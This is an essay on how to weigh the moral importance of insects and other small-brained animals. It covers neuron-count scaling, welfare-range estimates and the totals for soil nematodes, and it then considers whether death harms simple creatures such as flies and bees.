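Brian Tomasik collects the main arguments on his website, Reducing Suffering. One comes from Robert Wiblin, who asks us to imagine Mouse+, an animal whose brain contains everything in a mouse's brain plus a lot of extra machinery. Mouse+ can do everything a mouse can and more. The extra abilities should presumably count for something, so Mouse+ should count for more than the mouse.

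This is hard to deny if the extra machinery lets Mouse+ feel dread, because it then has a new way to suffer. If the machinery only sharpens its eyesight, it's less clear why a burn should matter more. The argument also doesn't establish how much more Mouse+ counts, and a human brain isn't simply a bee's brain with additions.

Another argument involves dividing a brain. Suppose a surgeon moves half of your brain into another body, and each half adapts until it can support a person. If each half counted as much as the original, the surgeon would have doubled the total moral importance just by cutting. Someone who finds that absurd will say each half counts half as much, so size matters. But the same case can support the opposite view, since there are now two people who can suffer, and the law would give each a vote. Tomasik suspects that most people would give the two more concern than the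 original person, though perhaps not twice as much.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has a version without the surgery. In Tomasik's account of it, a digital brain runs on wires, and someone slides an insulator down the middle of each wire, so that current flows on both sides but can't cross. There are now two circuits side by side, each doing what the original did. If such a small change can't double the total amount of experience, the original circuit, which was twice as large as each new one, must have had twice as much experience as each of them.

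Bostrom rejects this conclusion. He thinks the insulator turns one mind into two, and that the size of the wires never mattered. Before the change, the two sides of each wire were linked, but afterwards one circuit could stop while the other carried on. His view seems better, because otherwise an engineer could make a suffering computer suffer more by rebuilding it with thicker cables. But when only some of the wires have insulators, it's unclear whether there is one mind, two, or something like one and a half.

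A bigger brain also does more things at once. Humans have about a thousand times as many neurons as rodents. The regions that generate pleasure, called hedonic hotspots, are also about a thousand times larger in humans, taking up about a cubic centimetre compared with a cubic millimetre in rodents. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne argued in 2005 that humans presumably have a much greater capacity for pleasure and pain than mice because they have more of the relevant neurons and receptors.

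That inference would work if each neuron added its own share of feeling, but the parts of a large brain don't all suffer together. Suppose a rat's brain contained a thousand subroutines, each as complex as an insect's brain. When the rat hurts its foot, many of those subroutines keep passing along information as before. An injured insect has no such unaffected subroutines, so the rat's injury may cause much less than a thousand times as much suffering as the insect's.

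### Why a small brain might count for just as much

In Tomasik's main example on the other side, Harry, a human, is doing jumping jacks to music when 500 neurons in his knee signal pain. His brain is also producing 500 enjoyment signals, so he isn't sure whether to stop. A minute later only 50 neurons signal pain, and he decides his knee doesn't really hurt. Sam, a snail, is moving towards something that arouses him sexually, and his nervous system produces five enjoyment signals. An experimenter then shocks him, which produces 50 pain signals, and he recoils at once.

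Harry barely notices 50 pain signals, but for Sam they are ten times as strong as anything opposing them. Perhaps the badness of an experience should be measured on the creature's own scale. A fly that dies from an electric shock may use fewer neurons than a person who stubs a toe, but the shock is the most overwhelming thing the fly experiences.

Carl Shulman replied that Harry could still make choices if someone turned down all his pleasures and pains by a factor of ten. He would lose only some of the finer gradations, and he might remember his earlier experiences as stronger and richer. Tomasik answered that Sam would report the same thing if someone turned his feelings down, so each is still comparing his feelings with his own past ones. This is true, but it doesn't show that Harry's scale and Sam's are equally long, because their choices reveal only how each creature's feelings compare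 with its other feelings.

A more complex brain can probably distinguish more grades of pleasure and pain. In *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, the philosopher Adam Shriver describes two accounts of how these grades might be arranged, both taken from an unpublished draft by Henry Shevlin. On the "compression account", the extra grades fit between the same two extremes, so the worst pain is no worse than in a simpler brain. On the "expansion account", the extra grades push the extremes further apart, which would make larger brains count for more. Shriver finds no particular reason to prefer the expansion account.

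Small brains also produce more kinds of behaviour per neuron. By one count, worker honeybees have 59 distinct behaviours, compared with 22 in North American moose, 44 in De Brazza's monkeys and 123 in bottlenose dolphins. These totals depend on what an observer treats as a single behaviour ("removing dead bees from the hive" is one of the 59), but a moose has vastly more neurons than a bee and doesn't seem to have a correspondingly wider range of behaviours.

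Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven point out in *Are Bigger Brains Better?* that large animals need larger neurons for basic physical reasons, and that big brains contain many copies of similar circuits. The copies add precision, detail and storage, but rarely a new kind of ability. If moral weight depends on how often a brain runs whatever process produces pain, the moral gap between a bee and a human may be much smaller than their neuron counts suggest. This is a good reason to give small brains more weight per neuron, but it doesn't show that bees and humans count equally, because the extra detail might matter too.

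### The branch predictor

The argument from a creature's own scale has a strange result for very simple systems. A branch predictor, for example, is a circuit in a computer processor that guesses which way a program will go at a fork, such as an instruction to open a file only if the password is correct. The guess lets the processor start work early. Each guess is either right or wrong, which is one bit of information.

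If we treat the predictor as a tiny agent whose only goal is to guess correctly, a wrong guess is the worst thing that can happen to it. If we measure harm on each agent's own scale, that is as bad for the predictor as the worst thing that can happen to a person is for that person. A processor that made a billion guesses a second and got 1 percent of them wrong would produce ten million of these catastrophes every second. Tomasik thinks a failed prediction is obviously trivial compared with a predator tearing a conscious zebra to pieces.

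The same problem arises for the simplest creature that can feel, so it isn't enough to reply that a branch predictor feels nothing and therefore has no scale of feeling. Suppose the creature can feel only a faint itch or nothing at all. The itch is then its worst possible experience, so according to the argument it would be as bad as torture. To compare the itch with a person's pain, we need to know how long the creature's scale is, as well as where the itch falls on it.

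The result also depends on how we describe the goal. If the predictor's goal is to avoid delay, a wrong guess causes a delay of a fraction of a second, and the worst outcome would be an endless delay, which almost never happens. We can't tell from the circuit which description is correct.

Tomasik finds a weight that rises gradually with complexity more attractive than a cutoff, which would give equal weight to every creature above some minimum of complexity and none to anything below it. A cutoff brings back the arbitrariness problem. He is undecided about the details, but cares to some degree about both brain size and the number of individuals.

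### Scaling laws

The simplest gradual weight is a power of the number of neurons:

weight = (neurons / human neurons)^*k*

A human always has a weight of 1, and the exponent *k* determines how quickly the weight falls as brains get smaller. The table uses 1 million neurons for the honeybee, which is between the counts for workers and drones, 140,000 for the fruit fly, and 302 for the worm. With *k* = 1, the honeybee's weight is 1 million / 86 billion, or 1/86,000. With *k* = 0.5, it is the square root of that, or about 1/293.

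| *k* | Honeybee | Fruit fly | Roundworm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.188 | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/39 |
| 0.4 | 1/94 | 1/207 | 1/2,400 |
| 0.5 | 1/293 | 1/784 | 1/16,900 |
| 1 | 1/86,000 | 1/614,000 | 1/285 million |
| 2 | 1/7.4 billion | 1/377 billion | 1/81,000 trillion |

The choice of *k* affects these weights far more than the uncertainty in the neuron counts does. If the human brain had 61 billion neurons instead of 86 billion, none of the weights would double, whereas raising *k* from 0.5 to 1 divides the worm's weight by 16,900.

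Someone who chooses *k* = 0 thinks that each brain has a single subject, whose feelings can be as good or as bad as anyone's however many neurons produce them. The example of Harry and Sam supports this view. Choosing *k* = 1 suits the view that feeling is the sum of many small contributions, so twice as many neurons produce twice as much feeling.

An exponent between 0 and 1 fits the idea that large brains mostly repeat and refine what small ones do. Tomasik guesses 0.4. He feels that a human matters at most 100 times as much as a cockroach, despite having about 100,000 times as many neurons, and 100,000^0.4 is 100.

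For *k* to be above 1, feeling would have to come from the interactions between neurons. A network of *n* neurons has *n*² possible one-way connections, counting those from a neuron to itself, which suggests *k* = 2. But real brains have very few of these connections. A human neuron connects on average to about 7,000 of the brain's 86 billion neurons.

We can test these views on the divided brain. If the whole brain has a weight of 1, each half has a weight of (1/2)^*k*, and the two halves together have a weight of 2^(1 − *k*). Dividing the brain therefore leaves the total weight unchanged when *k* = 1, doubles it when *k* = 0, and halves it when *k* = 2. If the two resulting people together matter more than the original person but less than twice as much, *k* must be between 0 and 1.

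But suppose someone keeps cutting until all 86 billion neurons lie in separate dishes. With *k* = 0.5, each neuron has a weight of about 1/293,000, so together they count for about 293,000 people. Even with *k* = 1, they count for one person. Hardly anyone believes either result. The formula is therefore only plausible for nervous systems that can feel, and we can't use it to work out which those are. At the other end of the scale, elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, so an elephant would count for about three people if *k* = 1 and nine if *k* = 2.

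### Whether to count neurons at all

Neuron counts are appealing partly because they seem to match people's existing views about the moral value of animals. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies how to compare the interests of different species, asked 526 people how many of each animal would equal one adult human in moral value. The median answers were 2 elephants, 4 chimpanzees, 50 pigs, 50 cows, 1,000 chickens and 1,000 lobsters. These numbers correlate very strongly with the animals' neuron counts.

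The match is only approximate. By the survey's figures, the human count is 320 times a chicken's and 160,000 times a lobster's, but the median answers value the two animals equally. The median answer for chickens implies a *k* of about 1.2 and the one for lobsters about 0.6, so no single exponent fits both. The correlation was just as high when the researchers replaced the median answers with the animals' rank order. Respondents also disagreed widely. Depending on the species, 14 to 33 percent said one animal was worth one human, while 18 to 32 percent said no number of animals would equal one.

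Shriver adds that people's intuitions about animals may be no better than judgements of cuteness. A cuteness score would also match the intuitions fairly well, since chimpanzees are cuter than pigs, pigs than chickens, and chickens than shrimps.

He assumes that moral weight depends on good or bad feelings, and looks for evidence that more neurons produce stronger ones. In people, the evidence is mixed. One study found that people with a thicker cortex in certain areas were more sensitive to painful heat, but chronic pain most often goes with less brain volume in regions linked to pain. In 2013, a team led by Tor Wager trained a computer program to detect acute physical pain from brain scans with more than 90 percent accuracy. To do this, the program needed to use areas where activity falls during pain as well as areas where it rises.

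These results count against the simple idea that more active neurons mean more pain. They are weaker evidence about how flies compare with humans, because people's brains are all roughly the same size, and a relationship might appear only when brains differ in size by a factor of a hundred thousand.

Shriver also has a thought experiment that doesn't depend on human data. He takes a small network that turns two inputs into an output, and replaces one of its direct connections with a chain of five neurons, each of which always makes the next one fire. The network now has 62.5 percent more neurons. If weight were proportional to the number of neurons, its weight would also rise by 62.5 percent, even though it still gives the same output for every input.

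Someone who favours neuron counts can reply that evolution tends to remove useless neurons, so the extra ones in a real animal are usually doing something. Shriver accepts that this gives the counts some value. But in that case the counts matter only as an imperfect guide to what the neurons do. How much information a brain can process also depends on how many connections its neurons have, how far apart they are and how fast they signal. Smaller brains have an advantage in some of these respects, and nobody can yet measure all of them for a whole brain.

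The best argument for counting neurons may be that some abilities, such as representing a pain's location on the body, require a minimum number of neurons. But if those abilities are what matter, it makes more sense to test for them directly, especially since bees can do several things that scientists thought required a large brain. More intelligence might even make some pain easier to bear because, unlike a dog, a patient can tell herself that an injection will soon be over.

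Shriver doesn't conclude that we should ignore neuron counts. Weighting animals by neuron count is better than giving them no weight at all, which is what economists usually do when they add up the effects of a policy. In its summary of his report, Rethink Priorities recommends using neuron counts as one part of a combined score.

### Welfare ranges

*Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates* (Fischer, 2023) is the best-known attempt at such a score. An animal's *welfare range* is the distance between the best and the worst it can feel at a given time. The estimates assume that the equal-status view is true and that only pleasure and pain matter for welfare. On those assumptions, a welfare range of 0.1 means roughly that an animal's best and worst experiences are a tenth as intense as a human's.

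Suppose chickens have a range of 0.1, life in a cage is half as bad as a chicken's life can be, and life in a barn is a quarter as bad. If a human's welfare runs from −50 to 50, a chicken's runs from −5 to 5. Moving the chicken from the cage to the barn raises its welfare from −2.5 to −1.25. That gain of 1.25 is 2.5 percent of the distance from neutral to the top of the human scale, so a year in the barn instead of the cage does as much good as about nine extra days of healthy human life.

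Nobody can measure the intensity of an animal's feelings directly, so the researchers began with theories of what pleasure and pain are for. An animal might use feelings to recognize what is good or bad for it, to compare options on one scale, or to learn. The researchers then searched the scientific literature on 11 farmed species for more than 90 traits that are relevant to these functions, such as parental care and the ability to stop doing something that no longer brings a reward.

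They fed the results into several models and ran repeated random simulations to get a range of estimates for each species. They also partly adjusted for the speed of experience. Some animals can see flicker in a light that looks steady to us, which may mean they experience more each second. Finally, they reduced each estimate to allow for the chance that the animal feels nothing.

| Animal | Low (5th percentile) | Median | High (95th percentile) |
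|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Honeybee | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Black soldier fly | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 |
| Silkworm | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 |

The bee's median is about 1/14, roughly 6,000 times the weight it would get from its neuron count as a fraction of a human's. In *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations*, Vasco Grilo found that the formula with *k* = 0.188 gives results close to those in Fischer's 2024 book about the project.

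Many people find it implausible that a bee has a larger range than a salmon, and so does Rethink Priorities. It let the result stand because the two ranges overlap heavily and it knew of no non-arbitrary way to adjust them. It suspects that fish score low mainly because scientists have studied them less.

A more serious problem is that researchers rarely have evidence that an animal *lacks* a trait, which could make the estimates too high. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* acknowledges this, and notes that many of the least-studied traits concern emotion. The project replies that it treats missing data as evidence for a smaller range, and that future research will probably find some of the missing traits. It would accept lowering the estimates by 25 to 50 percent for this, but not by 90 percent.

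The scoring is also crude, because an animal either has a trait or doesn't, so human parental care and a chicken's count the same. Counting traits also makes very small scores unlikely. If a model gave equal credit for 90 traits, the lowest score above zero would be 1/90, far higher than 1/86,000. So the gap between these estimates and the neuron counts partly reflects a choice of method, and research on bees won't close it.

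Assuming that only pleasure and pain matter also raises the animals' figures, because it leaves out friendship, knowledge and achievement. The project calculates that dropping this assumption would reduce the figures by about two thirds at most. That is small compared with the uncertainty in the table, where the high estimate for a bee is more than six times the median.

Rethink Priorities calls the numbers placeholders, and still had the same ones on its website in August 2026. It is more confident about some broad comparisons. If the animals are sentient and only pleasure and pain matter, it gives a 60 percent chance that the welfare ranges of all the invertebrates it studied are within a factor of 100 of those of the pigs, chickens and fish.

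### Multiplying by probability and by numbers

To find out how much an entire population matters, one multiplies the weight of each animal, if it can feel, by the probability that it can and by the number of animals. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* lists average probabilities of 47 percent for bees, 45 percent for fruit flies, 29 percent for black soldier flies and 7 percent for *C. elegans*. (The welfare ranges in the table above already include this step, so multiplying them by the probability again would count the same doubt twice.)

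A few high estimates pull up the worm's average. Most are very low, and the median probability is only 0.4 percent. The average is still the right figure for this calculation, which is meant to reflect the small chance that worms feel as well as the large chance that they don't.

Nematode worms matter here because there are so many of them. *Cost-effectiveness accounting for soil nematodes, mites, and springtails* (Grilo, 2025) uses an estimate of 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes in the world's topsoil, or about 54 billion for every living person. It also counts 10^19 soil arthropods, about 95 percent of them mites and tiny wingless creatures called springtails. If a nematode's expected weight is more than 1/54 billion of a human's, nematodes together count for more than humanity.

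Very few of the views so far give a number that small. Suppose each soil nematode has 302 neurons and a 6.8 percent chance of feeling. With *k* = 0.5, the expected total weight of all soil nematodes is about 220,000 times that of all living people. With *k* = 1, it is 13 times as large. Humanity has the larger total only if *k* is above about 1.13, and with *k* = 2, all the nematodes together count for fewer than 400 people.

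Grilo puts the expected welfare range of a nematode at 6.68 × 10^−6, or about 1/150,000, of a human's, which makes nematodes' combined welfare range roughly 360,000 times humanity's. He concludes that most efforts to do good have their largest effects on soil animals, by changing how people use land. If a charity saves a child's life, for example, the child will eat food from farmland that might otherwise have been forest or pasture, and different numbers of nematodes live in each type of land.

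These totals measure how much is at stake, but they aren't enough to decide what to do. Having more nematodes would be better if the average nematode's life is good and worse if it is bad. Nobody knows which is true, or how to find out. Even someone who accepts all of Grilo's numbers could reasonably conclude that only research is worth funding.

According to *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*, Fischer rejects others' extension of his project's numbers to worms because he thinks the method doesn't apply to silkworms or to anything as simple or simpler. The post argues that extending the project's assumptions anyway would make microorganisms matter far more than nematodes. This seems a better reason to doubt the method than to worry about microbes, since its weights fall more slowly than populations grow as organisms get smaller, so the smallest will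 always matter most.

The problem remains even if we leave out the worms. In an exchange under *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations*, a commenter accepted that soil animals with more neurons deserve attention but was unconvinced about nematodes. Grilo had pointed out that even if we ignored every animal with fewer neurons than a shrimp, we would still have to consider soil ants and termites. The evidence that insects feel is much better than the evidence that worms do.

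### Ways of resisting the total

Sebo uses the name "rebugnant conclusion" for the idea that vast numbers of tiny animals could matter more than we do. The name is a play on the philosopher Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", which says that a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members all have excellent lives. In both cases, many very small amounts of welfare add up to more than a smaller number of large ones.

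Sebo thinks that people who want to maximise total welfare may have to accept this in theory. In practice, they can still give humans a lot of attention, because we know much more about helping each other than about helping insects, and people who neglected themselves entirely would soon be unable to help anyone else. This makes the conclusion easier to accept, but only for as long as we know so little about helping insects.

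One way to reject the conclusion is to ignore tiny probabilities. If a stranger promises you an unimaginable fortune tomorrow in return for your wallet today, you should probably keep the wallet, even if the promised sum is so large that a one-in-a-trillion chance of it would look like a good deal on paper. Perhaps we should treat the chance that worms feel in the same way. But 7 percent isn't tiny, and people routinely insure their homes against fires that are less likely than that. This reply requires arguing that the real probability for worms is far lower, and that is very hard to argue for bees and flies.

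Caution about risk is more promising. Nematodes have nervous systems similar to one another's, so probably either most of them feel or none do. Helping a trillion of them is therefore closer to one large gamble than to a trillion small ones, and if the 7 percent figure is right, there is a 93 percent chance that the effort achieves nothing. Someone who wants to be fairly sure of doing some good can reasonably help chickens instead. In May 2026, Rethink Priorities argued against putting all of one's resources into any single cause, because that requires extreme confidence in one's judgements about moral weights, the effects of one's actions and risk.

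A more radical response is to refuse to add up small harms. Suppose we can save either one person from torture or a trillion people from a hiccup. Many people would prevent the torture however many hiccups there were, because no one with a hiccup has a complaint close to the victim's. If a worm's worst experience is like a hiccup, then on this view no number of worms could outweigh a person in agony.

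This view has to explain at what point harms stop adding up. If the effort were the same, most people would prevent a thousand and one fractures rather than a thousand slightly more painful broken legs, and they would usually prevent many harms rather than one that is only slightly worse. A long enough series of such choices leads to preventing a vast number of hiccups rather than one case of torture. Someone who refuses to add harms together has to reject one of the steps, although the two harms compared in that step are nearly the same.

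Whether a harm is small also depends on whose scale we use. Being burned alive is a small harm to an ant only if the ant's whole range of feeling is tiny compared with ours. If the ant's pain is as intense as a person's would be, each burning ant has as strong a complaint as a burning person, and refusing to add up small harms gives us no reason to dismiss it.

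## What death takes from a simple creature

Burning an ant to death may harm it in two ways, by making it suffer and by taking the rest of its life. Killing it painlessly would still take the rest of its life. Many people think the suffering matters much more. They object to farms where animals suffer, but they are happy to eat animals that lived in comfort and died without pain or fear. McMahan (2015), in *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death*, calls this view "humane omnivorism" and asks what could justify it. The same question arises for insects if they can feel.

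### The pain of dying

In *Creepy-Crawlies and the Long Dreamless Sleep*, Story (2022) describes spraying insecticide at the spiders around his front door. A second later, thirty or forty of them came down on their threads, writhing. Some curled up as soon as they hit the ground, and others stumbled off before dying. He now objects to killing them this way, but thinks swatting a mosquito is probably fine. A swat destroys the whole body in a fraction of a second, much as an explosion would destroy a person's, so there is hardly time for pain.

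He was replying to his colleague Daniel Burkett, who supposed in an article for the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, that being squashed might hurt a lanternfly about as much as a bad papercut hurts a person. Which of them is right probably depends on the swat, since a glancing blow can leave an insect moving for minutes. If the swat kills the mosquito instantly, the only objection left on its behalf is that it loses the rest of its life.

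### The deprivation account

Philosophers have long puzzled over how death can be bad for the one who dies, since the dead are never in pain, bored or lonely. The usual answer, called the *deprivation account*, is that death is bad for someone because of the good life it prevents. Suppose an explosion instantly kills a woman of forty who would otherwise have had forty more good years. She doesn't suffer, but her life contains much less good than it would have.

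On this account, death is not a misfortune for a creature if the rest of its life would have been more bad than good. Whether a fly loses anything by dying therefore depends on what its remaining days would have been like, which nobody knows. Being killed quickly by a swat might be better for a fly than spending an hour dying in a spider's web.

On the simplest version of the account, a death is worse the more good life it prevents. McMahan objects that the worst time to die would then be just after one begins to exist. If people begin to exist at conception, a fertilised egg that dies at once would suffer a greater misfortune than someone who dies at twenty. Yet hardly anyone would see a terrible loss if the sperm and egg had died just before they met, and it's hard to believe that dying a moment later makes such a difference.

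### Time-relative interests

McMahan thinks the badness of a death depends on how much good life the creature loses and how closely its mind at the time of death would have been connected to its mind when it enjoyed that good life. These connections include lasting memories, desires about the future and intentions that the creature later carries out. A twenty-year-old has many of them, but a fetus has almost none, so it has only a weak interest in its future, even though that future is long.

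He calls this a *time-relative interest*. Its strength depends on how much reason there is to care about the creature's future for the sake of the creature as it is now.

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which 1 unit is the value of all the good life the fly has left, and a connection of 1 would be as close as a connection can be:

| | Dog | Fly |
|---|---|---|
| Good life remaining | 1,000 units | 1 unit |
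| Connection to that future | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Loss on the simple deprivation account | 1,000 | 1 |
| Loss on McMahan's account | 1,000 × 0.3 = 300 | 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 |

On the simple account, the dog's death is as bad as the deaths of 1,000 flies, and after the discount it is as bad as the deaths of 30,000. If flies had no connection to their futures, each would lose nothing by dying, so the deaths of a trillion flies would also add up to nothing. Vast numbers of insects could still matter because of their pain, but not because of their deaths.

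Multiplying the two factors is a simplification, because McMahan doesn't say how much weight each one has. A single figure for connection also leaves out how connections fade over time. A dog may be fairly closely connected to itself next week and hardly connected to itself in ten years.

This discount does not apply to pain that a creature feels now. Suppose a slow poison causes the fly pain worth 0.05 units. On the simple deprivation account, death is twenty times as bad for the fly as the pain, but on McMahan's account the pain is five times as bad as death. Someone could therefore object to poisoning flies but not to swatting them, without thinking that a fly's pain is especially terrible.

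### Future pain and future pleasure

In *The moral significance of animal pain and animal death*, Harman (2011) is puzzled by the claim that people have strong reasons not to hurt animals but no strong reasons not to kill them. She considers four views that would support this claim, including McMahan's, and rejects them all.

Her counterexample to McMahan is a horse called Tommy, who has a serious illness. Without treatment, he will live comfortably for five years, then suffer horribly for several months and die. With surgery tomorrow, he will suffer much less severely for two weeks and then have fifteen healthy years. Surgery is clearly better for him. But if we discount what happens to Tommy five years from now, it seems we should forgo the surgery to spare him the two bad weeks.

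McMahan replies that Tommy will be alive in five years whatever we choose. Tommy will then have a strong interest in not being in agony, and we have to take that interest into account now.

This reply doesn't work when the choice is between life and death. Suppose we can save a dying animal, which will then have a few pleasant days, five years of feeling neither good nor bad, and finally several weeks of intense suffering. If we discount the distant suffering more than the pleasant days, we might have to conclude that saving the animal is better for it. McMahan agrees that this is the wrong answer.

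To avoid this, McMahan draws on the common view that there is a reason not to create someone who would be miserable, but that the prospect of a happy life is no reason to create anyone. He thinks that if an animal's mind has no connection to its future, keeping the animal alive is much like creating a new one. On this view, the animal's future misery is a reason to let it die, while its future happiness can make up for some of that misery but is no reason to keep it alive.

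This view gives the right answer about the dying animal, but it has an odd result for flies if they have no connection to their futures. We would have a reason to kill flies whose lives will be bad, but no reason, for their own sake, to spare those whose lives will be good. McMahan also considers a weaker version, in which future happiness gives us some reason to keep an animal alive, but less reason than an equal amount of future suffering gives us to let it die. The weaker version seems better, because if tomorrow's pain would be bad for a fly, it's hard to see why tomorrow's pleasure wouldn't be good for it.

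That is also the best argument for the view that any sentient being with good experiences ahead of it loses something by dying. Someone who holds this view can accept that a fly's mind changes completely overnight, because the same animal still wakes up and feeds.

### Replaceable creatures

Singer holds that creatures with no sense of themselves as existing over time are *replaceable*. If one dies painlessly and an equally happy one comes into existence in its place, the world is no worse.

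In *Why/when Is Killing Wrong or a Harm?*, teaching notes adapted from a book by the philosopher Clare Palmer, Hettinger asks which desires a killing frustrates. People want to go on living and to finish projects that take years, such as raising children. A creature with no sense of its own future can want neither. At most, it wants to continue what it is doing, such as chewing its cud. If a painless killing frustrates only that desire, it seems no more wrong than taking a bowl of food away from a dog.

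Even if flies are replaceable, killing one may still be a loss. Someone who crushes a fly on a window usually doesn't create another, so if flies are happy, there is one fewer happy fly. A larva may survive because it has less competition for food, but the person who killed the fly can't tell whether this will happen.

In *Suffering and Moral Status*, McMahan (2021) describes the extreme case, an *unconnected individual* that feels pleasure and pain but has no memories, desires, intentions, hopes or fears. He thinks such an individual is replaceable, doesn't matter in itself, and is little more than the place where some experiences happen.

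Its pain still matters. McMahan thinks we have a reason to stop the pain for the creature's own sake, but can have no such reason to water a plant. He says that an unconnected individual has "moral standing" but not "moral status", because he reserves "moral status" for beings that matter in themselves. Most writers use the term more broadly, so that a creature whose pain we have reason to relieve for its own sake has some moral status.

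Killing can also wrong someone without harming them. A person might know that her remaining life will contain more bad than good and still want to live. Killing her painlessly might not harm her, but it would wrong her because it would fail to respect her as someone who matters. McMahan finds nothing in an unconnected individual that would call for this kind of respect, since it has no will to override and consists of little besides its experiences.

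### Whether bees and flies live only in the present

Story imagines a human being, M, who wakes up every morning with no memories of earlier days and with new desires, all about the day ahead. On Monday, M learns that an explosion will kill M in bed on Friday night. Story thinks M has no selfish reason to mind, since Monday's M will be gone by Tuesday. He suspects that insects live in the present even more than M does, so death probably isn't bad for them.

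But if the explosion were at noon on Monday, M would lose the afternoon. Likewise, if a fly's mental life were continuous for only a minute at a time, a swat would still take the rest of that minute, which is a very small loss but not zero.

Bees seem to use what they learned one day to guide what they do the next. Carruthers, in *Invertebrate Minds* (2007), describes bees that the biologist Thomas Seeley observed after their feeding site ran out near the end of the day. The next morning, a few of them flew back from time to time to check it, while the others waited in the hive and ignored dances that advertised other sites. When a bee danced for the old site, the waiting bees went back to work there.

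A team led by Randolf Menzel caught bees just as they were leaving for a feeder, released them somewhere else and tracked them by radar. The bees first flew in the direction they had been about to take. They looped around, apparently lost, and then flew either straight home or straight to the feeder and then home. That some could fly straight to the feeder from an unexpected place suggests that they remembered how landmarks were arranged, not just a fixed route.

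Bad experiences can also change how an insect behaves later. Undark's *If Insects Feel Pain, Should They Be Protected in Research?* reports that after a fake spider attacked bumblebees on a flower, the bees approached suspect flowers cautiously and sometimes fled from flowers with no spider.

Fruit flies are known to do less than bees, but they form long-term memories and can keep a cue in mind after it is gone. So neither bees nor flies are strictly unconnected individuals, which have no memory at all. McMahan suspects that only "the really lower forms of animal" are, and in his later chapter he allows that there may be no such individuals. But he also considers there the view that creatures with only very weak connections over short periods lack moral status in his narrower sense too, and these might include the fly.

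How strongly a creature is connected to its future depends on what counts as a connection. A bee may know where food is without remembering its earlier visit, as someone can know that Paris is in France without remembering how they learned it. If only memories of one's own past count, it is doubtful that even dogs have strong connections to their futures. If every lasting effect of experience counts, even a worm that has learned its way through a maze has some connection. It seems more reasonable to say that the connection is stronger when more of a creature's mental life carries over. Bees would then have a weak connection, and flies probably a weaker one.

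None of these experiments shows that insects' memories are conscious. Story concedes that bees can remember places, but he doubts that more than a few insects have enough memories and desires to connect one part of their lives with another. He may be right, but his point that a mosquito has only about 200,000 neurons adds little support, because neuron counts are a poor guide to what an animal can do.

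### Plans that death frustrates

In *Not to Harm a Fly*, the entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood (1988) claims that insects are conscious and have plans for their own lives, if only for the immediate future, and that death frustrates these plans. He argues partly on this basis that we should spare insects whenever doing so is little or no burden to us. If he is right, a bee on its way somewhere loses something by dying, even if it has no sense of its life as a whole.

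Carruthers gives the best argument for applying the word "plan" to a bee, although he doesn't share Lockwood's moral conclusion. He thinks an animal has real beliefs and desires only if the two are separate states that combine to produce action. A bee that knows there is nectar 200 metres from the hive in a certain direction can use this information to fly out when it wants nectar, and can reverse the direction to fly home when it is full. This use of the same information for different goals is hard to explain if each behaviour is a separate reflex.

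Bees also seem to check what other bees tell them. In one experiment, researchers put rich sugar solution on a boat in the middle of a lake. Bees that had visited the boat danced to advertise it, but the bees watching them didn't go. As the researchers moved the boat towards the far shore, more and more of the watching bees flew to it. Distance alone can't explain this, because the boat was getting further away.

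Even if bees have plans, frustrating those plans explains only a little of what is bad about killing them. If death merely stops a bee from reaching its hive, closing a window in its path does the same. Lockwood could reply that a bee behind a window can form new plans and a dead bee can't. That is true, but this reply counts everything the bee would have gone on to do as part of the loss, so it relies on the deprivation account again.

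### Carruthers on sympathy for insects

Carruthers thinks frustrated desire is also what makes pain matter. People on certain forms of morphine report that a pain feels just as it did before but that they no longer care about it, and we then have no reason to feel sorry for them. He concludes that bees and jumping spiders are *possible* objects of sympathy whether or not they are conscious, since they want things and can fail to get them.

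The morphine case suggests that a pain isn't bad if the person doesn't mind it at all, but it doesn't show that a frustrated desire is bad when nobody feels anything. Francescotti asks whether what matters morally is the sensation of pain or the frustration of desire, and it may be both.

Carruthers then denies that we are *required* to feel sympathy for insects. Suppose a man watched a serial killer murder his family and later finds the killer sinking in quicksand. Nobody could blame him for feeling no sympathy, even though the killer is suffering. Carruthers admits that the killer's guilt explains this and that a bee has done nothing wrong. But he suggests that being an invertebrate might be another reason sympathy isn't required.

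He doesn't explain why it would be. He treats it as a "fixed point" that invertebrates make no direct moral claims on us, and says that believing otherwise would be a serious moral perversion. He recognizes that this is hard to reconcile with other common beliefs. If frustrated desire is the basis for moral concern, and insects have frustrated desires, it is hard to say why dogs' suffering makes claims on us and bees' suffering doesn't. He resolves this by giving up, or greatly weakening, the belief about dogs.

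He prefers contractualism, which bases morality on rules that rational agents could agree to. Animals can't take part in such an agreement, but he argues that it would protect all humans, including infants, because a society that left some of them out wouldn't be stable. Readers who are more confident that torturing a dog is wrong than that bees don't matter will take his argument as a reason to care about bees.

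### Crushing, freezing and poisoning

A fly loses the same future however it dies, so methods of killing it differ mainly in how much they hurt. Crushing is probably the least painful if it is instant. Freezing is harder to judge because an insect that the cold has stopped from moving may still feel pain, and a briefly chilled fly can recover when it warms up. Slow poisoning looks worst, although Wild Animal Initiative, a research organisation, says too much is unknown to recommend any particular insecticide, or any other method of pest control, as more humane.

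Anaesthetic might prevent the pain. According to *Lockwood on Insect Pain* (2011), Lockwood made his students anaesthetise insects before any experiment they would expect to hurt a mouse. An insect that dies under anaesthetic still loses its future, and the views differ on how much that matters.

| View | The fly's loss of life, by any method | Any pain from freezing or poison |
|---|---|---|
| Simple deprivation account | Bad if the rest of its life would have been good | An additional harm |
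| Time-relative interests | Close to nothing | Probably the main harm |
| Replaceability (Singer) | Matters only if no equally happy fly takes its place | An additional harm |
| Frustrated plans (Lockwood) | Bad if the fly was trying to do something | An additional harm |
| Carruthers | Makes no direct claim on us | Makes no direct claim on us |

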